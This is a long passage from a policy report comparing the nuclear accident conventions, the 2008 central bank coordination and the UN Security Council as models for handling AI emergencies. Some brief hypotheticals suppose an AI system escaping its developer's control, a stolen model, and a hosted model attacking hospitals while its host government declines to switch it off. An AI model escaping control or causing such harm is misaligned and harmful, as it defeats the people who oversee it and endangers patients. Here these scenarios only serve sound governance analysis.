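Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that Cold War tensions blocked binding rules until Chernobyl, when the disaster revealed a threat to life that no government could ignore and the IAEA offered a place to negotiate. This is plausible, but it leaves out how much of the work had already been done. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on mutual assistance and on reporting radioactive releases that cross borders in 1984 and 1985, so the experts who met in Vienna in the summer of 1986 could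 turn existing advice into obligations.

The Soviet government also wanted a treaty. Its silence had embarrassed it, and in mid-May Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international warning system, about ten days after G7 leaders had called for a convention on reporting. Other governments could also agree easily, because none of them had to accept inspectors, safety rules for their reactors or instructions from the IAEA. Governments did not adopt a binding treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994.

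### What a state must report, and who decides

Under Article 1, the Early Notification Convention applies to an accident that meets three conditions. The accident must involve a facility or activity on the convention's list, which includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores, medical isotopes and spacecraft power sources. Radioactive material must be escaping or likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. Because a likely release is enough, the duty to notify can begin before anything has leaked.

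The early notification convention sets no radiation level at which a release becomes significant. The state where the accident happens decides whether a release is significant, and the IAEA has no authority to find that the state should have notified. WHO has a stronger position because it can follow up unofficial reports. Under Article 4, the IAEA passes on the notifications it receives. Under Article 6, a neighbour that fears contamination can ask for further information, but only after the notifying state has begun to provide some. That state need only respond as far as is "reasonably practicable".

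Once an accident meets these three conditions, the state must notify the IAEA and the countries that are or may be affected "forthwith", which is stricter than a deadline in hours if a government takes it seriously and looser if it does not. This first message covers what happened, when and where. Under Article 5, the state must then promptly send whatever it has of the following:

- the facility involved, the cause and the likely course of the accident;
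- the quantity, composition and height of the release;
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it;
- monitoring results, and the predicted behaviour of the release over time;
- the protective measures taken or planned outside the site.

The duty covers only data "as then available", with updates to follow. This is sensible because it leaves a government no excuse for waiting until it understands the accident. Every party and the IAEA must also keep a contact point open at all hours.

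The list of facilities does not include nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" give notice of accidents that the convention doesn't otherwise cover, and in 1986 the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would do so for accidents with weapons. Within days, in October 1986, a fire broke out on a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles off Bermuda. Moscow informed Washington within about a day, although the convention was not yet in force. Such a promise has some value, but a government can drop it whenever secrecy matters more. Leaving weapons out was probably one of the concessions that allowed states to agree in five months.

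In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that does not occur in nature. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none reported one. Researchers later concluded that the release most probably came from the Mayak reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, which Russia has denied. Even if they are right, Russia could have argued that it had no duty to notify, because the concentrations over Europe were too low to endanger anyone's health. The convention's procedure for settling such disputes is too slow to help in an emergency. The parties must first consult, and either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only after a year, though states can opt out of both.

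### Help on request

The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) provides for assistance on request. Any party that needs help may ask another state directly or go through the agency, whether or not the accident happened on its own territory. A state that receives a request must promptly answer whether it can help and on what terms, but it is not obliged to agree. The agency must contribute whatever resources it has set aside, pass the request on to others who may have what is needed, and coordinate the response if the requesting state asks it to.

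Foreign teams work under the overall direction of the state that invited them, unless the two sides agree otherwise. The sending state names someone to supervise its people and equipment in cooperation with the local authorities. Either side can ask to end the assistance at any time.

Much of the convention deals with money and legal risk, which can delay a rescue for days. The requesting state reimburses the assisting state unless the help is offered free of charge. In deciding whether to charge, the assisting state must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. Foreign staff whom the requesting state has accepted are immune from arrest and prosecution there for what they do in the course of their duties, and their equipment cannot be seized.

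Article 10 puts nearly all the liability on the state that asked for help. If a foreign team injures someone or damages property while assisting, that state may not sue the team, must deal with claims from third parties, and must compensate the helpers for deaths and injuries on their side, except in cases of wilful misconduct. States may reject these liability rules when they join, or refuse to apply them to gross negligence. They may also opt out of the main immunities. A government should therefore check which terms a prospective helper has accepted before it needs help.

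The same questions would arise if a government invited foreign engineers into its networks to contain an AI system. The engineers would see confidential data and might break something, and few companies would send their staff without knowing who would pay.

By mid-2025 the Early Notification Convention had 135 parties and the Assistance Convention 129, according to the IAEA (2025). All five recognised nuclear powers belong to both. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists WHO and three other international organisations among that convention's parties.

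### The machinery around the conventions

A duty to notify is of little use if nobody is available to receive the notification. Since 2005 the IAEA has run an Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, created to give states round-the-clock help with nuclear and radiological events, including security threats, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Centre*. The IAEA's *From Preparedness to Resilience* reports that the centre has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby. The centre goes into full operation when a report meets set criteria, for instance when a power plant declares an emergency. Going into full operation is an internal staffing decision and creates no duties for states.

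Governments send their notifications through a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). They must report an emergency whose effects may cross a border, and the IAEA encourages them to report lesser events that could worry the public. On 1 January 2024, for example, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the Japanese prefecture of Ishikawa. Just over an hour later, the agency's duty manager received a message through USIE that the earthquake might have affected six nuclear power plants. An update around midday confirmed that all was normal. The plants had released no radiation, and Japan almost certainly had no legal duty to report the event.

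In the year to mid-2025, states used the system to share 35 events. Users also received more than 220 posts about Ukraine, where the war has put nuclear plants at risk. The Early Notification Convention refers throughout to accidents, so its wording fits wars poorly, but the IAEA responds to emergencies whatever their cause. After military strikes on Iran, the IAEA (2026) told its governing board in March that it had immediately focused on possible radiological emergencies.

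The agency keeps a register, the Response and Assistance Network, of experts and equipment that states could send abroad. Registering commits states to little, since they still decide whether to help "on a case by case basis", as the IAEA puts it. Most requests concern small events. In 2021 the agency answered requests from Thailand with its first virtual assistance mission. In 2024 it helped Liberia deal with a radioactive source found in a storm drain at the country's largest hospital. Liberia joined both conventions within the following year or so, perhaps because of that help.

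A joint plan divides the work among international organisations. The World Meteorological Organization, for example, predicts where the wind will carry a release, and WHO can call on specialised medical teams. The NEA surveys what governments outside the accident country decide and recommend. This work matters because conflicting advice from foreign governments was one of the problems of 2011.

The IAEA often rehearses these arrangements. It held thirteen exercises in the year to mid-2025, most limited to one task, such as analysing a damaged reactor or informing the public. Every three to five years it stages a full-scale exercise. The IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025) describes the one held in June 2025, in which more than 75 countries and ten international organisations spent 36 hours responding to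 a simulated accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant. Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures, and foreign teams measured radiation from the air and on the ground. The IAEA (2025) had announced it as the world's largest exercise of its kind, though by its own earlier count 83 states took part in the 2017 exercise.

Less has been published about how participants performed in these exercises than about who took part. The best figure comes from the October 2021 exercise in the United Arab Emirates, in which 112 laboratories around the world analysed radiation data and sent back their findings, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*. The exercise tested whether they could respond quickly as well as measure. For most exercises, the public cannot tell how long governments took to reply or how many made mistakes, which is what a designer of an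 AI exercise would most want to know.

The public mostly sees a single number, the event's rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the NEA introduced in 1990. The scale runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States is rated level 5. A rating depends on the harm to people and the environment, the damage to the barriers that contain radioactive material, and the loss of safety systems. The state concerned assigns the rating, often provisionally, and the IAEA publishes it. INES is meant to explain events to the public. A high rating has no legal consequences, and emergency managers are not supposed to base protective measures on it.

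### The test at Fukushima

An earthquake struck Japan at 14:46 local time on 11 March 2011, and within an hour a tsunami had flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and cut off most of its electricity. The IAEA's seismic safety centre alerted the agency's emergency centre about an hour and a half after the earthquake, and the emergency centre contacted the Japanese authorities. The Japanese government declared a national nuclear emergency at 19:03. That evening the authorities informed the agency of a heightened alert at the plant, and the agency passed this on. The system worked by comparison with 1986, when the Soviet Union did not promptly report the Chernobyl accident.

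The quality of the information was a bigger problem than how soon it first arrived. Three reactors melted down over the following days, hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings, and the agency in Vienna often had little to add to what was already on Japanese television. In its 2015 report on the accident, the agency acknowledged that communication with the official contact point had been difficult early on. Yukiya Amano, then Director General and a former Japanese diplomat, flew to Tokyo on 17 March to ask for faster and more detailed information. Communication improved after that visit and once agency liaison officers were working in Tokyo.

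Japan's severity ratings also lagged behind the accident. The Japanese regulator provisionally rated it at level 4 on 12 March and at level 5 on 18 March. By then the head of the French nuclear regulator had publicly put it at level 6. On 12 April Japan raised the rating to level 7, the same as Chernobyl, after estimating the total release at 370,000 to 630,000 terabecquerels. That was roughly a tenth of Chernobyl's release but well above the threshold for level 7, which is in the tens of thousands of terabecquerels.

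Most of that material had escaped in March, so the new rating in April reflected how severe the accident had been several weeks earlier, but many people thought it meant the accident was getting worse. The IAEA could not have corrected the earlier ratings itself, because Japan was responsible for assigning them. Reluctance explains only part of the delay, since an honest regulator with poor data will also rate an accident too low at first.

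The agency offered help on the first day, asked for forecasts of where the wind would carry the release, sent teams to measure radiation, and later led an expert mission to the site with Japan's consent. It could not inspect the plant without an invitation or require Japan to hand over data, and it had no clear mandate to publish its own assessment of how the accident was likely to develop. Much of the foreign help, especially from the United States, came through bilateral arrangements.

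Critics complained that the agency was slow and did little more than relay what Japan had told it. Amano answered, correctly as a matter of law, that national governments were responsible for safety and that the agency was not a safety watchdog. But other governments needed an independent assessment and had to produce their own. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres from the plant, while Japan had evacuated people within 20 kilometres and told those between 20 and 30 to remain indoors. Residents and foreigners had no neutral body to explain the difference.

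Japan and South Korea also disagreed about the duty to notify. On 4 April the plant's operator began to release more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea to make room for far more radioactive water. South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it properly. Japan held that the convention did not require notification because the discharge posed no significant danger across the border. Japan may well have been right about the danger, but its neighbours had to take its word, because the state discharging the water also decided whether it had a duty to notify them.

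Greater authority for the agency would probably have done little for the reactors. The first core began to melt within hours, and the staff on site lacked electricity, pumps and working instruments, which an order from Vienna would not have supplied. The agency could have improved everyone else's decisions, such as which areas to avoid, whether to fly home and which food to stop importing.

The Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, which the IAEA's members endorsed in September 2011, expanded the agency's role in an emergency. Besides passing on messages, the agency must now analyse the available information and set out how the accident might develop. The plan also provided for prompt fact-finding missions, with the consent of the state concerned, and encouraged governments to offer rapid-response teams through the agency's register.

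In 2011 Amano suggested that the agency select reactors at random for safety reviews, but governments kept the reviews voluntary in the plan. The plan also called for considering proposals to amend the two conventions, but their main obligations have not changed since 1986. The agency's newer tools depend on cooperation too. Its Reactor Assessment Tool, which turns technical readings into coloured diagrams that officials can understand, relies on data from the country that has the accident. That country may have reason to withhold information, but 54 states now share their own radiation measurements through an IAEA system, so the agency also has readings from elsewhere.

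### What a regime gains without a power to declare or order

The conventions mainly save time, because governments know before an accident whom to call, what data to send and who pays if a foreign helicopter crashes. They can also send the first message before agreeing that an emergency exists. Unlike a report to WHO, a message on the IAEA's system cannot lead to an international declaration. This probably makes it easier to report early and be wrong, as Japan did in January 2024. The conventions don't fully protect a country that reports an accident. Many countries restricted Japanese food after Fukushima, and they would have done so whatever the conventions provided.

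The conventions' weak powers also make them easy to join. The nuclear states have joined a system in which they provide information and keep control of decisions, whereas some governments rejected even WHO's modest 2024 amendments. For an AI body that needs both the United States and China from the start, this is a strong argument for beginning with notification and assistance.

The nuclear model is weaker when applied to AI, partly because radiation can be detected from abroad. Sweden discovered Chernobyl without Soviet help, and European laboratories detected the ruthenium release of 2017 even though every government denied knowing its source, so a state that conceals a large release can expect to be caught. An AI system that escapes its developer's control, or a stolen model, may leave no comparable trace abroad until it does damage. A duty to notify would therefore depend more on the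 honesty of the state concerned, and an AI body would need other sources, such as reports from cloud companies, security researchers and the developers' own staff.

The other difference is who can limit the harm. After a reactor accident, the affected neighbours can protect themselves to a fair degree by sheltering people and checking food, and the state with the reactor has a strong reason to bring it under control. Suppose instead that a hosted model, one that runs on its provider's computers, is attacking hospitals in one country from a data centre in another. Under rules like those of 1986, the country under attack could ask for help, but it could not require the other government to have the model switched off. If that government disputed the evidence or did not want to lose the service, the attack would continue while the two governments consulted.

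## How central banks and finance ministries coordinate in a crisis

No world authority can give orders to central banks during a financial crisis, just as the IAEA cannot order a government to act during a nuclear accident. No general treaty obliges one country to rescue another's banks. Yet in October 2008, with the world's banking system close to collapse, central banks and finance ministries took very large joint measures within about a week, relying mostly on powers they already held at home.

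### October 2008 by date

The crisis had begun more than a year earlier. As American homeowners defaulted, banks lost money on mortgages and became reluctant to lend to one another. European banks were especially vulnerable because many had paid for dollar investments with short-term loans, which they had to keep renewing. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, dollars became very hard to borrow.

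On Wednesday 8 October, the central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland jointly announced interest-rate cuts. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), lowered its main rate by half a percentage point to 1.5 per cent, according to its *FOMC statement* (2008). The Bank of Japan expressed strong support but did not cut. China's central bank did not join the statement but cut its own rates later that day, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Seven major central banks cut interest rates* (2008).

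The cuts did not stop the panic, and American share prices fell by about 18 per cent that week. A lower interest rate makes loans cheaper, but it does not make a bank willing to lend to another bank that may fail the next day.

On Friday 10 October, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Washington. In a plan that fits on one page, the G7 (2008) agreed to:

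- use all available tools to keep the most important financial institutions from failing;
- unfreeze the credit markets and give banks broad access to cash;
- make sure that banks could raise enough capital, from governments if necessary;
- keep national deposit insurance robust and consistent;
- restart trading in mortgage securities where appropriate.

The plan contained no sums, deadlines or penalties, and DW's *Tackling the Credit Crunch* (2008) reported the next day that the details were still sketchy. Because the plan was so vague, each government could pursue the common aims under its own laws and with its own money, and nobody had to negotiate a text that parliaments would then have to approve. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble, and its policy-setting committee endorsed the plan on 11 October, according to the IMF's *World Finance Chiefs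 Back Action Plan to Combat Crisis* (2008).

Soon afterwards, on 12 October, euro-area leaders agreed to guarantee new bank debt and put capital into banks. Britain announced the next day that it would put £37 billion into three banks, and on 14 October the United States set aside $250 billion to buy bank shares. Britain had published its scheme two days before the G7 met, so the G7's plan partly gave a common direction to measures already under way.

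The promise about deposit insurance addressed the problem that an emergency measure protecting one country can easily harm another. On 30 September, the Irish government had guaranteed the deposits and most of the debts of its big banks without agreeing this with its neighbours. This gave British savers a reason to move their money to Irish banks, which made matters worse for British banks.

At two in the morning in Washington on 13 October, before European markets opened, the Federal Reserve (2008) announced that it would supply the central banks of the euro area, Britain and Switzerland with as many dollars as their commercial banks wanted. It made the same offer to the Bank of Japan a day later. The Fed provided the dollars through swap lines, which are agreements between two central banks to exchange currencies.

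### How a swap line works

Suppose that the European Central Bank (ECB) needs $10 billion for 28 days, at a time when one euro buys $1.25. The transaction has four steps:

1. The ECB credits the Fed with €8 billion and receives $10 billion. Both sides agree to reverse the exchange in 28 days at the same rate.
2. The ECB lends the dollars to commercial banks in the euro area, which pledge securities or other assets as collateral.
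3. The Fed leaves the €8 billion on deposit at the ECB instead of lending it out, so the ECB keeps control of how much of its own currency is in circulation.
4. After 28 days the commercial banks repay the ECB. The ECB then returns the $10 billion to the Fed with interest and gets its €8 billion back.

The Fed takes very little risk when it swaps dollars for euros with the ECB. A fall in the euro costs the Fed nothing, because the two sides fix the exchange rate at the start. If a commercial bank that borrowed the dollars defaults, the ECB takes the loss. Money and Banking's *Central bank to the world* points out that this leaves the credit risk with the central bank that knows the borrowers.

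*The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018) is the fullest account of the programme and describes how the Fed designed it. Sheets headed the Fed's international finance division and proposed the emerging-market lines to its policy committee, while Truman and Lowery had worked at the US Treasury. The foreign central banks typically paid one percentage point more than a standard measure of expected overnight rates. That rate was attractive in a panic but expensive once markets had recovered, so banks stopped borrowing without being told to. The Fed also kept the right to approve every drawing, even on the unlimited lines.

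The amount outstanding on the Fed's swap lines rose from $62 billion in mid-September 2008 to $500 billion at the end of October, and peaked at more than $580 billion in mid-December. Of that, the ECB had drawn over $310 billion, the Bank of Japan over $125 billion, the Bank of England $50 billion and the Swiss National Bank $16 billion. The Fed closed the lines in February 2010 but reopened several that May, when the European debt crisis worsened, and made those permanent in 2013. When the pandemic struck in 2020, the Fed again offered dollars to fourteen central banks, and drawings reached $449 billion, according to Exante Data's *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic*.

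Sheets and his co-authors judge the lines a success. As former officials they might be expected to, but independent research mostly supports them. They cite a study by William Allen and Richhild Moessner, who found that the lines relieved the dollar shortage very effectively. The study also found that borrowing costs fell substantially only after the Fed removed the limits on 13 October.

The dates also suggest that central banks, though able to act within hours of a decision, took more than a year to recognise how much they needed to do. Dollars had been scarce since the summer of 2007. The Fed opened its first swap line, of $20 billion to the ECB, that December, but the sums remained too small for ten months.

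### Why the response was so fast

The central banks could set up swap lines without anyone's permission. The Fed's committee could approve one in a telephone conference, and its foreign partners could lend the dollars under their own rules. Finance ministries had less freedom. The US Treasury could buy bank shares only because Congress had passed a rescue law on 3 October 2008, four days after the House of Representatives rejected an earlier version. Even in finance, few institutions have all their powers before a crisis. The Fed itself gained one during this crisis, when Congress allowed it to pay interest on the money that banks keep with it, which let it lend far more without losing control of interest rates.

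The officials also knew one another. Central bank governors meet regularly in Basel, Switzerland, at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. The Fed had run swap lines with other rich countries for decades and had used them to supply dollars after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At the IMF's annual meetings in October 2008, the governor of Mexico's central bank, Guillermo Ortiz, asked Fed officials in person for a line, and the Fed granted it by the end of the month. The central banks agreed on common wording and announced their measures at the same time so that markets would see them acting together.

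Only the Fed could supply the dollars that other central banks needed, because it could create them. The central banks of the euro area held about $200 billion in foreign currency, much less than the $310 billion that the ECB eventually borrowed. Other central banks had enough reserves, but they would have had to sell American government bonds during a panic to turn them into cash.

South Korea's experience suggests this difference mattered. Its central bank first lent dollars from its own reserves, which did little to calm the market. Research by Naohiko Baba and Ilhyock Shim, summarised by Sheets and colleagues, found that loans funded through the Fed's line did reduce the strain. Investors could see that these loans did not use up reserves the country might need later.

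The Fed also had its own reasons to help. European banks that could not borrow dollars at home rushed to borrow them in New York when the market opened, which pushed up the interest rate the Fed was trying to control. Foreign banks were also selling American mortgages to raise cash. Lending to the ECB therefore helped the American economy. It also earned interest and carried almost no risk.

Chatham House attributes the result to four conditions: the harm struck all the major economies alike, officials understood its cause, the institutions already existed, and a few people could decide quickly. It acknowledges that the success is disputed, but the conditions are a useful check on any plan for AI. An AI emergency might hurt one power and leave its rival untouched, and nobody may know the cause for the first few days.

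The closest equivalent to the Fed would be the company that runs a dangerous hosted model, or the government that can give it orders. Only they could switch the model off, which is the remedy every other country wants. But the Fed made money by helping, whereas a company that switches off its best model loses money, and its government may lose a strategic advantage.

### What governments built afterwards

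The main new institution was the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which replaced a smaller forum that the G7 had founded in 1999. Under its charter (2012), the FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from twenty-four countries and territories and the European Union, along with the IMF, the World Bank and several bodies that set financial standards. Larger economies have more seats, but all decisions require consensus.

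The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has no power to give orders. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and the *FSB Articles of Association* (2013) let members withdraw from any decision that conflicts with their own law or policy. The FSB relies instead on persuasion, with members promising to apply the agreed standards and submit to peer reviews. The results appear in public reports to the G20.

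Twice a year, the FSB and the IMF look for unlikely events that could do great damage to the world economy. According to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023), the aim is to find weaknesses and possible remedies, not to predict crises. Officials present the findings to senior policymakers at the spring and annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. The exercise has no trigger, and its findings oblige no one to act. It gives ministers a regular occasion to discuss possible disasters. Ministers responsible for AI mostly lack such an occasion.

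The most practical reform is "resolution", in which an authority takes control of a failing bank, keeps its essential services running, and makes shareholders and bondholders bear the losses. It gives governments an alternative to the choice they faced in 2008, when they had to either let a very large bank collapse or rescue its owners and creditors with public money. The main tool is a "bail-in", which cancels the existing shares and turns bonds into new shares. Since 2015 the FSB's standards have called for the largest banks to issue enough bonds that can be converted this way for a bail-in to restore their capital.

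For each of these banks, regulators from its home country and the main countries where it operates form a crisis management group. They agree in advance who will do what, exchange information and work on a resolution plan. The home authority makes the central decision, and the others decide how to treat it under their own laws. Without preparation, a step legal in Zurich could have no effect in New York.

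A resolution authority also needs a little time to act, but many financial contracts let a bank's trading partners cancel as soon as it gets into trouble. Lehman's partners cancelled hundreds of thousands of contracts within weeks, which destroyed much of the bank's remaining value. In its resolution standard, the FSB therefore asks countries to let the authority suspend this right briefly, for example for up to two working days. During the pause, the authority can move the contracts to a healthy bank or restore the failing one. The bank must keep making its payments, and its partners may cancel if it misses one.

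A Swiss order would not automatically bind a trading partner whose contract is under English or American law, so eighteen large banks agreed in 2014 to add terms recognizing foreign stays to their contracts with one another. AI companies and their cloud suppliers could similarly sign contracts that permit a two-day suspension when a named authority requests one. This would not need a treaty, but it would work only among the companies that signed.

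### Credit Suisse in March 2023

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, was the first real test of these plans on a global bank. After years of losses and scandals at the bank, customers withdrew as much as 12–15 billion Swiss francs a day in early October 2022. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had already stepped up meetings of the bank's crisis management group that summer. It prepared two valuations and drafted a resolution order, which it shared in English translation with the group's foreign members. By March 2023, FINMA needed five days to prepare a resolution, down from seven to ten.

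The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in California set off a second run on Credit Suisse. On 15 March 2023 Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank for help and arranged to borrow up to 50 billion francs. Foreign authorities received the near-final resolution documents on Saturday 18 March, and the resolution plan was ready by Sunday. That day the Swiss government instead chose a takeover by Credit Suisse's larger rival UBS. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) details both options.

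| | The resolution that FINMA had prepared | The takeover by UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Would have lost everything | Received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs |
| Holders of the riskiest bonds (about 16 billion francs) | Would have lost everything | Lost everything |
| Holders of other bail-in bonds | Would have received shares in the bank instead | Lost nothing |
| New lending from the central bank | Up to 100 billion francs | Up to 200 billion francs in two facilities |
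| Further losses on certain assets | No separate guarantee in the plan | UBS to bear the first 5 billion francs, the government the next 9 billion |

Swiss officials feared that a bail-in of more than 50 billion francs, a week after several American banks had failed, could spread panic. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, was unwilling to let Switzerland be the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse calmed the markets, and by August UBS had given up the government's guarantee.

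The officials may have exaggerated the danger. The FSB interviewed representatives of thirteen large investors, who had expected a bail-in and thought the bank's troubles were specific to it. A Swiss expert group also found that most of the people it consulted considered a global crisis much less likely than the Swiss authorities did. But these people gave their opinions after the markets had calmed, and the authorities had to decide before Asian markets opened on Monday.

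The FSB concluded that its framework was sound because it had given Switzerland a workable alternative. That is too generous a verdict from the body that wrote the framework, since the plan was meant for a crisis and officials did not trust it when one came. The FSB's review also lists unresolved problems. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission saw legal problems in issuing new shares to American bondholders over a weekend, and the commission had joined the crisis management group only after an invitation in November 2022. The loss to holders of the riskiest bonds surprised investors so much that authorities in London, Hong Kong and the European Union had to issue statements to reassure them.

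The preparation still helped. Because officials had spent months drafting the law, the government was able to introduce a public guarantee for emergency loans by decree and use it in the takeover. FINMA could also have fallen back on the prepared resolution if UBS had walked away. Over that weekend, officials used parts of their plan and improvised the rest, and an AI body should probably expect to do the same.

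### Countries without swap lines, and accountability at home

A network that relies on trust and national power excludes some countries. By the end of October 2008, the Fed had swap lines with fourteen central banks, ten of them in advanced economies. The other four, in Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea, could each draw up to $30 billion. Fed staff chose those countries because they were economically important, had followed disciplined policies and were likely to benefit. The Fed refused Iceland's request for a line. According to the economist Eswar Prasad, cited by Sheets and his co-authors, Chile, Indonesia, Peru and the Dominican Republic also asked without success.

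The Fed had to limit which countries it helped, and caution protected American public money. But its mandate is domestic, and a country that it turned down had nowhere to appeal. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, discussed the four countries with the Treasury Secretary and the Secretary of State, and reported that they were the right ones from "an economic perspective and a diplomatic perspective". Donald Kohn, then the Fed's vice-chairman, later called it "uncomfortable" to judge "the soundness of other countries' policies".

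The IMF was the obvious alternative for everyone else. When it learned of the Fed's plans, it rushed to create a new emergency loan, but no country used it, partly because going to the IMF looked like an admission of failure. According to Chatham House, poorer countries also had little say in the rules that followed the crisis. If help in an AI emergency depended on American companies and agencies in the same way, allies would probably receive it first, and some countries might receive none.

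The officials who ran the rescues were also hard to hold to account at home. Members of Congress criticised the swap lines more strongly as the sums grew, but the Fed did not release the transcripts of its 2008 meetings until 2014, and even then it blacked out the names of some countries that had asked for help. The Swiss government used an emergency decree to deny both banks' shareholders a vote on the takeover. The lower house of parliament voted against the financial support in April 2023, but this had no effect because the government had already committed the money.

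Court review took even longer. In October 2025, two and a half years after FINMA wiped out the riskiest bonds, a Swiss court held that the regulator had lacked a proper legal basis for doing so. FINMA said it would appeal. The authorities acted quickly because only a few officials had to decide, but by the time the court ruled, reversing their decision would have been very difficult.

### Financial authorities and AI

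Financial authorities have begun to prepare for shocks that AI might cause, but mostly through monitoring and guidance. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a report on how authorities can monitor the use of AI in finance, including banks' dependence on a few suppliers. In June 2026 it consulted on good practice for financial firms that adopt AI.

On 31 August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, warned G20 ministers that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). He asked banks and technology companies to prepare for attacks or failures that disrupt many firms at once, or a technology they all share. He wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global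 financial system*). In October he set out further work on AI, and *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) also reported his concerns about government bonds and private credit.

None of these steps lets the FSB declare an AI emergency or give orders to a bank or an AI company. Chatham House suggests extending the FSB's crisis arrangements to financial shocks that involve AI, and Ngaire Woods, a scholar of global governance at Oxford, has proposed G20 rapid-response groups. Using the existing network for financial shocks makes sense because the officials already know one another and have the powers to act. If a flood of convincing AI-made rumours started a run on sound banks, central banks could lend to those banks as they did in 2008.

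Central banks and finance ministries might have to coordinate much faster in a future crisis. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on a single day in March 2023 and were about to withdraw another $100 billion, whereas FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, needed five days to prepare a resolution even after months of work. Money would also be of limited use if an AI system had broken into the computers that process payments. Central banks could keep the affected banks solvent for a while, but somebody else would have to find the AI system and shut it down.

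## Bodies that can require action: the Security Council, the oil-supply system and chemical weapons inspections

Central banks helped one another voluntarily in 2008. Governments have accepted less freedom to refuse under three other arrangements. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders to every UN member. The International Energy Agency, an organisation of oil-consuming countries, can require its members to cut oil use and share the oil that remains. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection, and the inspectors may arrive with only twelve hours' warning.

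Of the three bodies, only the Security Council has ever used its power to require action. Members of the International Energy Agency have had an oil-sharing system ready since the 1970s but have never activated it. No government has requested a "challenge inspection" since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997.

### Orders from the Security Council

Article 25 of the United Nations Charter commits all UN members to carrying out the Security Council's decisions. A binding order in an emergency takes two steps. The Council first determines, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace* explains that enforcement cannot begin without this declaration. The Council then decides what states must do. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as interrupting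 trade, transport, radio and other communications. Article 42 allows military action if those measures have failed or would not be enough.

The measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, so the Council could probably use the article to ban supplying computing power to whoever is running a dangerous AI system. A government could not object that its data centres are a domestic matter, because Article 2 exempts enforcement measures from the Charter's protection of domestic affairs. But the Council's orders bind states, so each government would still have to use its own laws to make a company obey.

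The Council can act quickly. Under Article 28, each of its fifteen members must keep a representative at headquarters at all times. When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Council demanded a withdrawal the same day and ordered a worldwide trade embargo four days later.

The main obstacle is the veto. Under Article 27 a decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can defeat it by voting no. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement measures. On 25 February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution on the invasion. Most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States and China, and either country could block an order against one of its own companies.

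The Council was much slower in two health crises than it had been over Kuwait. WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency on 8 August 2014, and the Council adopted resolution 2177 on 18 September, 41 days later. More than 130 countries co-sponsored it, and the Council found for the first time that an outbreak of disease was a threat to international peace and security. But it gave no orders of the kind it had given over Kuwait. It called on governments to lift travel and border restrictions, which many kept, and urged them to send medical staff and supplies. The resolution did help mobilise the UN, and the Secretary-General set up the organisation's first emergency health mission the next day.

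The Council took five months to act on COVID-19. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for a worldwide ceasefire on 23 March 2020, but the Council did not back him until 1 July, in resolution 2532. China had wanted the text to mention WHO and the United States had refused, so the Council eventually left WHO out. It demanded a halt to fighting in the conflicts on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, but few of the warring parties stopped fighting. The Council also described the pandemic only as likely to endanger peace, a weaker finding than Article 39 requires.

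The Council's procedures would have allowed it to adopt either resolution within a day, so the delays were political. An AI emergency could easily cause a similar dispute, for instance over whose account of the event to trust. Still, the Ebola resolution is a useful precedent because it established that a threat to the peace need not involve an army. If the permanent members agreed, the Council could declare an AI emergency and issue binding orders without a new treaty, but it would need outside experts to tell it what to order.

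### The Emergency Platform and the 2026 meeting on AI

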